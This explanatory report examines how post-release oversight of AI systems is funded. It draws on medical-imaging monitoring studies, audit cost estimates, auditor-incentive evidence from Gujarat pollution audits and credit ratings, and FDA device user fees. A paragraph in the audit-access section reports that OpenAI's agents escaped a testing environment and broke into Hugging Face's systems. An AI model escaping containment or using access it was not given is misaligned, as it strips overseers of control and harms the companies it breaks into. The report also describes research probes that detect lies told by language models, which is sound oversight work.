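# Who Pays for Continuous Oversight of AI Systems After Release

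## What does oversight after release involve, and why is it hard to fund?

Continuous oversight of an AI system means checking it repeatedly after release, through monitoring, re-testing, incident investigation and audit. Test results from before release become less reliable over time because developers update the underlying model, customers connect the product to new equipment and use it in ways nobody tested, and the incoming data drifts away from the training data. The overseer, meaning whoever does the checking, can be the vendor's own staff, an outside auditor, an insurer's inspector, a nonprofit evaluator or a public regulator. All of them need wages, data and computing power for as long as the system stays in use.

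The source of that money affects how long the checking lasts and how freely the overseer can report bad news. This problem has a longer history in medical devices, aviation software and bank models than in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessors of the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") AI rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

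### The tasks, in one hospital tool

A tool that reads chest X-rays returns a list of possible findings, such as a mass in the chest, which a radiologist then accepts or rejects. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, built a monitoring service for two commercial tools of this kind at two hospital groups in the UK's National Health Service, and ran it on past scans to simulate live use. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform, so their conclusion that such monitoring is feasible deserves less trust than their description of what it involved.

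Oversight starts with logging, because every later task depends on the records. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes an open platform for hospital imaging that records the inputs, outputs, time, model version and clinician's response for every reading. The platform in the British study kept raw data for only 30 days. The researchers tried to extract one site's data after that, so they could not check the images or the tools' readings there for drift.

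Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, its outputs, or the relationship between them. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, list its usual causes as changes in the patient population, scanners, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a mundane case at Clalit Health Services, where a new laboratory kit for one blood test gradually shifted the values going into a hospitalization-risk model, and monitoring detected the shift.

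For the chest X-ray tools, Luis and colleagues tracked three signals:

- They converted each image into a numerical summary and flagged unusual ones. At the site with surviving data this picked out 78 of 898 scans, most of them with real faults such as a badly positioned patient.
- For each finding, they estimated from the patient's age and sex how likely the tool was to report it, then kept a running tally of evidence that the odds had doubled or halved. They set the alarm threshold so that a stable tool would trip it about 5% of the time. Most findings stayed stable.
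- They measured how often human readers agreed with the tool, at ten points over three months. Agreement held steady at one site. At the other, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% with each session.

The rise in agreement could mean that readers were learning to trust the tool for good reason, or that they had stopped checking the scans carefully. The study cannot show which, because it lacked the true diagnoses. None of these signals establishes whether the tool is right, so someone has to re-read scans to find out. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays an autonomous tool has called normal, because staff report too few adverse events with medical devices for those reports to be enough.

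*High Time for Pathology AI* calls for an impact assessment, and sometimes a new validation, whenever the scanners, workflow, software or model change. It also calls for version records and a plan for rolling back updates.

Oversight after release includes investigating incidents. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system, runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes one that outlines arteries in the head and neck and kept crashing. Each crash report looked like a separate problem until an annual review of all of them traced the crashes to the very large images and thin slices that a new type of CT scanner produced. Whenever the algorithm failed, specialists drew the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround was 44 minutes, compared with 19 when they could correct the AI's version.

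The last task is outside audit, in which someone independent of the vendor repeats some of these checks and tests the vendor's claims. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose matching the timing to how fast things change, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance, reviews after releases and incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of the model's behavior.

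### What monitoring still lacks

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a catalogue of the obstacles. The report, written by NIST staff, draws on three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society.

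Anyone running the chest X-ray tool would recognize several of the gaps they found. Practitioners have no trusted standard for what to measure or how. They also lack "ground truth", the verified correct answers needed to score a system, and without it they struggle to detect drift. Logs are scattered across different machines and companies. There is no settled channel for sharing incidents, so a hospital that finds a fault has no obvious way to warn others. One participant observed that outside evaluations are "often one-off events". Participants could not agree on who should monitor systems or how often.

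Cost comes up throughout the opinions Rao and colleagues collected, both for computing and for the people needed to interpret results. But the researchers did not measure how common each obstacle is or what removing it would cost.

### Four kinds of cost

The bill for these tasks has four parts, and they behave differently when the vendor ships an update.

| Cost | What it pays for | What recurs with an update |
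|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers watching dashboards, radiologists re-reading scans, investigators | Someone has to judge every change; the routine watching goes on regardless |
| Data | Log storage, scans with confirmed diagnoses | Old test scans will do, unless the patients, scanners or task have changed |
| Access | Contracts, secure facilities, tools for inspecting the model | Little, unless the agreement or the tools cover only the old version |
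| Compute | Running the system through its tests | The full cost of every test repeated |

The best price data is for compute, and most of it comes from tests of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running a model once through a common software-engineering test at several hundred dollars, and through a longer test at up to about $2,200. Repeating the longer test after monthly updates would cost up to about $26,000 a year. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or a little under $2 a run.

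Whole audits cost far more than benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues "loosely estimate", with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one costs $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialized verification costs several million dollars a year. Compared with the benchmark prices, these figures suggest that skilled labor and access make up most of an audit's cost today. That may change, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the compute for larger security tests is becoming prohibitively expensive. It also reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. Costs are even less clear for hospitals. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* finds better evidence that the work continues after installation than of what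 it costs.

### How much an auditor needs

Money buys staff, data and compute, but an auditor gets access only if the developer grants it or a law compels it. Funders therefore have reason to ask whether more of one resource can make up for less of another. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this in November 2026 with three simulated audits, reported in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). In each audit they trained a small neural network, the "probe", to do the auditor's job. They varied how deep the probe's access to the audited model went, how many queries it got, and how large it was, using its size as their measure of compute.

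One audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More data and compute improved the estimate more than deeper access to the model did. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it with enough queries.

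The second audit tested whether a probe could catch a developer who cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to another input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however much data or compute it had. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised detection by 0.08 on average, and adding two of the model's internal layers raised it by a further 0.06 and 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

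The third audit used probes to detect lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer, 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without it. Using the layer with 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. But even with the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds.

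A well-funded auditor can therefore work around limited access when measuring fairness, but not when checking whether the developer is faking answers. The detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of lie, which suggests that a detector bought once may need rebuilding as models change, though Goyal and colleagues did not test this. These results are little help in estimating the cost of oversight, because the largest probe had only 200,000 parameters and the first two audits used small artificial classifiers.

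Real investigations can have far fewer resources than an auditor would want. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that the only outside investigation consisted of six days' work at OpenAI's offices by three researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR, plus any compute they used.

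### Why the money falls short

Much of the benefit of oversight goes to people who do not pay for it. When a radiologist re-reads a sample of "normal" scans, patients benefit, and so do other hospitals if the first one publishes what it found. One participant in the NIST workshops said that unless customers want monitoring, nobody has a reason to pay for the extra feature. Others pointed to the lack of any incentive to report incidents. Funding is easier to find when whoever would pay to prevent a failure is also harmed by it. The Mayo Clinic both builds and uses its algorithms, so each crash of the artery tool took up its own specialists' time. A crash is also easy to notice, whereas a wrong but plausible reading hurts the patient first, and the payer may never learn of it.

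Buyers have trouble judging the quality of oversight even when they want it. When a hospital chooses between two vendors, both will say they monitor their products, and the hospital will see a difference only when one of them misses a fault. The vendor that spends more on monitoring therefore has higher costs and nothing visible to charge for. Outside audits are of limited help because developers and assessors usually work under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues concede that a limited audit cannot detect intentional concealment. The public is even less able than the hospital to judge oversight. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, describe a chain of cloud hosts, application providers, users and affected people in which even the developers have only part of the information.

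Oversight is also hard to fund because sales revenue comes in early, while faults can take years to appear. Clalit trained its model in 2020 and the laboratory kit changed in 2023; Mayo fully released the artery tool in July 2021 and its failure rate climbed through much of 2024. A budget set at the time of sale has to cover problems that nobody has seen yet. Subscriptions ease this problem because customers can leave over a fault, but only if they notice it. Brundage and colleagues say that competition, reputation and legal risk have led most leading developers to do some safety testing, but that participation is neither universal nor consistent.

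### The ways of paying

The arrangements compared from here on are these:

- Vendor self-monitoring: the company that makes the system carries out the oversight and pays for it.
- Auditee-pays: the company under audit chooses and pays its own outside auditor.
- User fee: a company pays a regulator for a particular service, such as reviewing a product.
- Levy: all firms of a given kind must pay a charge that funds their overseer, whether or not they ask it for anything.
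- Appropriation: a legislature votes money to an agency from general taxation, usually each year.
- Insurance-driven audit: an insurer requires an inspection, performs it, or rewards it with a lower premium.
- Philanthropy: foundations or individual donors give money to an overseer, typically a nonprofit.
- Pooled fund: companies pay into a common pot, and an independent body spends it on overseers.

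These funding arrangements can overlap. A levy can pay into a pooled fund, and a regulator can receive both fees and appropriations. Brundage and colleagues think auditors' incentives would be better aligned if insurers or regulators paid them, rather than the companies they audit, but they call the evidence limited and don't recommend a payment model.

Names alone do not settle whether an arrangement works, so each later case faces the same four questions.

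1. Who bears the cost? The company that writes the check may pass it on to customers, as a vendor would by raising the price of the chest X-ray tool.
2. Who chooses the overseer? A company can pay for an audit without picking the auditor. An assigned auditor is one that somebody else has picked for it.
3. Who sets the budget? An overseer with a guaranteed income can still have too little of it, and one whose budget the audited company can cut has a reason to keep that company happy.
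4. Who sees the findings? In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report.

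## Does it matter who pays the overseer?

An auditor who depends on the audited company for income has a reason to go easy on it. How strong that reason is depends on a few quantities, and pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provide realistic values for several of them. Since 1996, a court order has required the state's more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state regulator each year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues collected prices and costs in this market before changing its rules in an experiment (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

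### The auditor's calculation

Suppose a plant pollutes above the legal limit. Its auditor can say so, or can file a false report that the plant complies. The false report pays when

*S* + *qV* > *pL*

Here *S* is what the auditor saves by making up the readings, *V* is the future income from this client, and *q* is the chance that an honest report loses the client. *p* is the chance that someone catches the false report, and *L* is what the auditor then loses.

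Plants in Gujarat paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. An auditor who skipped the travel and laboratory work saved about 26,000 rupees. Auditors could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, so one in the first year could collect two more fees, worth 48,000 rupees. If an honest report is certain to lose the client, a false report gains the auditor 74,000 rupees. The regulator's review of audit reports was mostly a formality, so the chance of being caught was probably low. If it was 2%, and being caught costs 500,000 rupees in lost certification and other business, the expected penalty is 10,000 rupees and the auditor gains a net 64,000 rupees by lying.

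The table changes one factor at a time, then combines three of the changes. The 45,000-rupee fee and the 20% chance of a re-check come from the experiment. The calculations assume that a re-check always exposes a false report.

| Change | Gain from a false report (rupees) | Expected penalty (rupees) | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74,000 | 10,000 | Lying, by 64,000 |
| Someone else assigns the auditor | 26,000 | 10,000 | Lying, by 16,000 |
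| Fee fixed at 45,000, plant still chooses | 116,000 | 10,000 | Lying, by 106,000 |
| Chance of being caught rises to 20% | 74,000 | 100,000 | Honesty, by 26,000 |
| Liability raises the penalty fivefold | 74,000 | 50,000 | Lying, by 24,000 |
| Assigned auditor, fixed fee and 20% chance | 26,000 | 100,000 | Honesty, by 74,000 |

Assigning auditors to clients removes the fear of dismissal, but an auditor whom nobody checks still earns more by skipping the visit. Raising the fee without other changes makes matters worse, because the auditor has more to lose if the client leaves. The fee still matters, because an auditor who is paid 24,000 rupees and spends 26,000 on measuring loses money on every honest audit.

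Re-checking is the only single change in the table that makes honesty more profitable than lying, and it works only if the penalty is large. If being caught cost 100,000 rupees instead of 500,000, a 20% chance of being caught would mean an expected penalty of 20,000 rupees, and lying would again be more profitable. Liability is a weak deterrent when detection is unlikely. With a 2% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 3.7 million rupees to deter a false report, and a small audit firm might be unable to pay that much.

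The penalty also depends on the auditor having honest business to lose. If all of an auditor's clients are polluters who would leave over an accurate report, it would lose them by being honest anyway, so the threat of decertification deters it much less. This is one reason to combine the changes. With all three in place, a plant would have to offer a bribe of more than 74,000 rupees to make a false report worthwhile for the auditor.

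### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator and covered all 473 plants that qualified for private audits in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
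- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds of these "back-checks" but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

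Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules to find out how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

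The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors still understated pollution. They reported 39% of the plants under the new rules as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. In 2010 fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution, relative to the limits, at the plants the researchers had assigned to it than at those it audited under the old rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people.

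Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

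The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above those limits. They had more reason to clean up because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants slightly over it. Accurate audits therefore changed behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them.

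#### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the new rules contributed, because every plant under those rules got all the parts. The sample was too small to test them separately. The results also don't show what random assignment, or payment from a pool, would achieve without back-checks.

The evidence about two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the assigned plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, interrupting a decline. That suggests accuracy pay helped, but anything else that changed at the turn of the year could have contributed. For example, the researchers had applied the pay formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked, which also gave auditors new information about how the researchers judged accuracy.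 Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at other such plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The same firms behaved differently under the two sets of rules, so the researchers could rule out some explanations. If higher income alone made auditors honest, for example, their reports should have improved everywhere. Higher pay could still have mattered in combination with the back-checks, by giving auditors more to lose.

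Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. It looks worth the money, though the cost figure omits part of what plants spent on cutting pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

#### What India adopted

Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the package in 2015. Its software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by one of the study's funders, found that the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks. Its officials were reviewing the reports themselves. Auditors therefore no longer had to fear dismissal, but they might still have profited from skipping the measurements. Regulators in two other states,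 Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but made no changes.

National rules followed in 2025. They provide for random selection of auditors and bar those with financial or family ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

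### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Agencies originally sold ratings to investors, but investors could easily share them with people who had not paid, and agencies began to charge the companies issuing the bonds instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

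Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose to match them after S&P began charging issuers. In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. This saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

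The comparison with Moody's rules out market-wide changes as an explanation, but not other changes within S&P. A higher rating is also not necessarily wrong. But S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general change of method seems unlikely to have produced that pattern.

Later studies measured the payments more directly. *Rating Agency Fees* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2023) uses the fees that local governments in Texas paid for ratings. Governments that paid more than expected received better ratings, after allowing for credit risk and the complexity of the bond. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* compares ratings of the same company in India by agencies that also sold it other services and agencies that did not. Those that sold other services rated the company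 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher on average. Among companies with the same rating, those that had bought other services also defaulted more often, which is good evidence that their ratings were too high. Both effects grew with the amount paid.

Agencies also seem to be more lenient with their most profitable clients after the original rating. Herpfer and Maturana (*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, 2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Agencies were slower to downgrade borrowers, and less likely to do it at all, when a downgrade would trigger a higher rate. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. This is probably the closest parallel to continuous oversight, where an overseer has to keep delivering bad news to an existing customer.

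Yet charging investors instead of issuers has not generally produced better ratings. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares Egan-Jones, an American agency that charges investors, with three agencies that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient, with similar or lower accuracy. Investors can also benefit from inflated ratings, because some institutions want to hold riskier bonds with higher returns and a generous rating lets them. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) presents evidence that Egan-Jones inflates ratings to suit such clients.

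These findings are compatible with the S&P result from 1974, because an agency can become more lenient when issuers start paying it and still outperform a rival that has less information. An overseer funded by an AI system's users could also face pressure to approve a product those users already depend on.

### Enron and the accounting firms

The best-known case of companies paying their own overseers is the financial audit. Enron, a Houston energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating profits in its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston office that handled its audit.

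In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen had a valuable reputation and thousands of other clients, so in hindsight Enron's $52 million was a poor reason to approve bad accounts. But the partners who handled Enron risked losing their biggest client immediately if they rejected the accounts, while they shared the risk of approving them with the rest of the firm.

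Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying their auditors. The act gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client, and created a nonprofit board that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to force companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt that. The act mainly raised the chance of being caught and the penalty for it, and reduced the other business an auditor could lose by displeasing a client.

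Research on whether fees sway accounting auditors has produced mixed results. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies buying relatively more non-audit services from their auditor showed more signs of managing their reported profits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the fees and whether auditors warned that a distressed company might not survive. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found that local offices of large audit firms were, if anything, stricter with the bigger clients that mattered more to them, perhaps because a failed audit of a large company brings larger lawsuits and more damage to the firm's reputation.

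None of these three studies could measure the truth independently, as the Gujarat back-checks did. They had to infer an auditor's leniency from the published accounts and opinions, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts. So the mixed results do not refute the Gujarat findings, but they suggest that the conflict is weaker where auditors are large firms and courts can impose heavy damages.

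### When letting companies pay can work

Defenders of having the audited company pay argue that an auditor's reputation, the threat of lawsuits and a broad client base can outweigh the wish to please any one client. Another advantage is that a company may give an overseer it hires information that outsiders cannot get. *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025), a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, credits such private information with enabling S&P to detect corporate fraud earlier and more accurately than Egan-Jones.

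Evidence from Gujarat offers some support for the reputation argument. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms whose clients had chosen them. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, but the firms ranged from roughly unbiased to badly wrong. Fees appeared to be about 12% higher at the 75th percentile of accuracy than at the 25th, although the sample is too small to rule out chance. Clients of the more accurate firms also received fewer costly penalties.

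The likely reason is that the regulator knew which auditors were good, so a relatively clean plant could hire one to signal that it had little to hide. Dirtier plants had no use for such a signal and bought cheap, inaccurate audits. Reputation kept a few honest firms in business, but the market as a whole remained dishonest. *The Market for Liars*, a theoretical paper, models a similar split between reputable auditors, who refuse bribes because they charge higher fees and want to keep doing so, and disreputable ones, who accept. In the model, as honest auditors become more common, their extra fee eventually shrinks, and so does their reason to refuse bribes.

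Reputation can discipline auditors when customers learn about failures. In *Reputation Effects in the Market of Certifiers*, Tóth (2014) studied the fall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and found that auditors with worse signals of quality lost business. However, few failures are as public as Enron's, and in some markets the auditor's work is hidden from customers.

Private credit ratings are a current example. They go only to the borrower and a limited group of investors, usually under confidentiality terms, and they help determine how much capital life insurers must hold. Bloomberg's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia Business School found such ratings systematically understate risk. The rating agency KBRA replied that the strongest evidence concerns speculative debt, a small part of the market, according to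 Private Equity Wire. Institutional Investor reports that specialized agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, compared with roughly 1,000 for the three largest agencies. The Financial Stability Board is concerned that companies collect ratings from several agencies and use the most favorable, according to Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025).

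The evidence on legal liability is mixed. The 2010 US Dodd-Frank Act made it easier for investors and the government to take action against rating agencies. HKUST reports that S&P became better at detecting fraud after the 2008 financial crisis, and attributes this to agencies' greater legal exposure. Egan-Jones showed no such improvement. But Herpfer and Maturana found that the major agencies' recent settlements with the US government did not stop them from protecting profitable clients. Lawsuits may do more to deter agencies from missing fraud, which eventually comes to light, than from downgrading a few months late.

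An auditor with many clients should have less to lose by reporting honestly on any one of them. If it has 50 equal clients, an honest report on one risks 2% of its income, while a public scandal over a dishonest report could cost it the other 98%. With only two clients, it risks half its income either way. Enron complicates this argument because a client that is minor for a firm can be vital to the office or partner who signs the report. Selling other services to a client can also make that client far more valuable than its audit fee suggests.

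Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses one as a client loses a large part of its market, and confidential contracts make it hard for outsiders to tell good evaluators from lenient ones. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, draws on nine high-risk industries to compare types of auditor, and classifies those chosen by the company as prone to leniency in order to win the next contract. It also recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. Brundage and colleagues would keep a private market but require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardize their terms so that companies cannot shop for favorable ones, and create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. This nonprofit would come closest to the back-checks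 in Gujarat, provided it repeated some of the tests instead of only reading the reports.

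## Who pays to watch medical AI once it is in use?

A company that wants to sell a chest X-ray tool in the United States pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to review the tool. Once hospitals are using it, the company pays to handle complaints and test its own updates, taxpayers fund FDA's routine inspections, and hospitals pay for any checking they do themselves. In Europe the company also hires a private certifier, which checks on the company every year.

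### The fees behind US device reviews

Most AI tools for radiology reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists a 510(k) fee of $28,653 ($7,163 for small businesses) for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A novel device of low or moderate risk needs a "De Novo" request, which costs $191,020, and most high-risk devices need premarket approval, which costs $636,732.

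The company also pays $13,785 a year to register each site that makes devices. At these rates, a company with one site and one 510(k) product would pay the FDA $97,578 over five years, and $68,925 of that would be for registration. The registration fee does not depend on how many hospitals use the product or how often the company updates it.

Congress first authorized device fees in 2002 and has renewed them every five years since, under laws known as MDUFA. The law sets base fees and a revenue target, which FDA adjusts for inflation before publishing each year's rates. According to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the target in the law was $350.7 million, inflation raised it to $393.7 million, and a bonus for meeting a speed goal brought it to $411 million. FDA collected $420 million and spent $410 million that year.

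About two-thirds of that year's user fees came from registration, which works more like a levy. FDA pools all the money and may spend it on any activity the law allows, so a company's payment does not buy the review of its own product.

Fees have grown much faster than tax funding. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) for FDA's whole device and radiation program. These figures include small sums from other fees, such as those for mammography.

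| Fiscal year | Fees ($ million) | Appropriations ($ million) | Fees as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 220 | 408 | 35% |
| 2025 | 395 | 447 | 47% |
| 2026 (enacted) | 459 | 455 | 50% |
| 2027 (requested) | 539 | 466 | 54% |

Fees cover a larger share of the cost of device review alone. FDA calculates that they covered 60% of it in 2025, up from 48% in 2021.

Congress attached conditions to device fees to keep them from replacing tax money. In fiscal 2025, FDA could collect the fees only if Congress appropriated at least $439 million for the device program, and could spend them only if FDA also spent at least $249 million of tax money on reviews. Both conditions were met, as Congress appropriated $447 million and FDA spent $272 million of tax money on reviews. The weakness of this design is that FDA would also lose the fees if Congress cut appropriations deeply enough.

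### What fees can fund after a sale

The law lets FDA spend device fees on some post-market surveillance, which means collecting and studying safety and performance data on products already on sale. FDA says this includes epidemiology studies, analysis of malfunction and injury reports, and evaluation of follow-up studies that it required when approving a high-risk device. It may not spend the fees on most enforcement after approval, on device tracking, or on inspections unrelated to a pending application.

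For the chest X-ray tool, fees can therefore pay an FDA analyst to notice a cluster of missed lung masses in the incident reports. If FDA then wants to inspect the company or take action against it, the money generally has to come from taxes. FDA spent $64.7 million of appropriations on device inspections in fiscal 2025. The device industry has about 30,000 registered sites, more than half of them abroad, according to FDA's fact sheet *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

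The published accounts divide fee spending by office and type of expense, so they don't show how much goes to safety work after devices are sold. The current agreement gives FDA an incentive to meet certain goals for premarket work by letting it raise extra revenue if it does. None of these goals concerns finding faults in devices already in use. In fiscal 2023, FDA met the goal for giving companies timely written feedback before they apply, which allowed it to raise an extra $17.3 million in fiscal 2025, about 4% of that year's revenue target.

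Congress could set broader terms for device fees, as it has for prescription drug fees. Since 2002 it has let FDA spend part of its drug fees on safety monitoring after approval, and in 2007 it removed the time limit on that work. The device industry's narrower terms therefore result from bargaining, and the latest round made them more explicit.

### The agreement for 2028 to 2032

The current device fee law expires on September 30, 2027. An FDA notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes how the agency prepared a replacement, known as MDUFA VI. From October 2025 to March 2026, the FDA negotiated with two trade associations, the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed) and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association. It also consulted patient groups, clinicians and academics monthly, but they were not parties to the deal.

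FDA published the draft in July 2026 and held a public meeting on August 5. Reuter (2026), in *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety*, reports that the agency plans to send the final package to Congress in January 2027. After the November elections, an FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Congress still has to pass the law and, as with all temporary funding, could miss the deadline.

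Most of the draft concerns speed. FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032* commits the agency and the industry to cutting the average time to a 510(k) decision from 128 days in 2028 to 112 in 2032. That average includes the time companies take to answer questions, whereas FDA's own goals count only the days when the agency has the application. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *MDUFA VI* that FDA would have to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 such days. The draft also adds a fee for early advice, which companies could later credit against certain application fees.

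#### What it offers on AI

The section on digital health commits FDA to building expertise in AI agents and generative AI, which would also help it review companies' plans for future updates. FDA would meet with industry at least once a year to discuss these technologies, and would let companies try new approaches to authorization through pilots or similar programs.

The same section includes a commitment to "promote approaches that balance premarket and postmarket evidence". Under it, FDA could ask for more data from AI tools in use, but it could also accept less evidence before sale in exchange for a promise to collect more later. The section sets no target for how often FDA should re-check an AI device or how quickly it should act on a fault.

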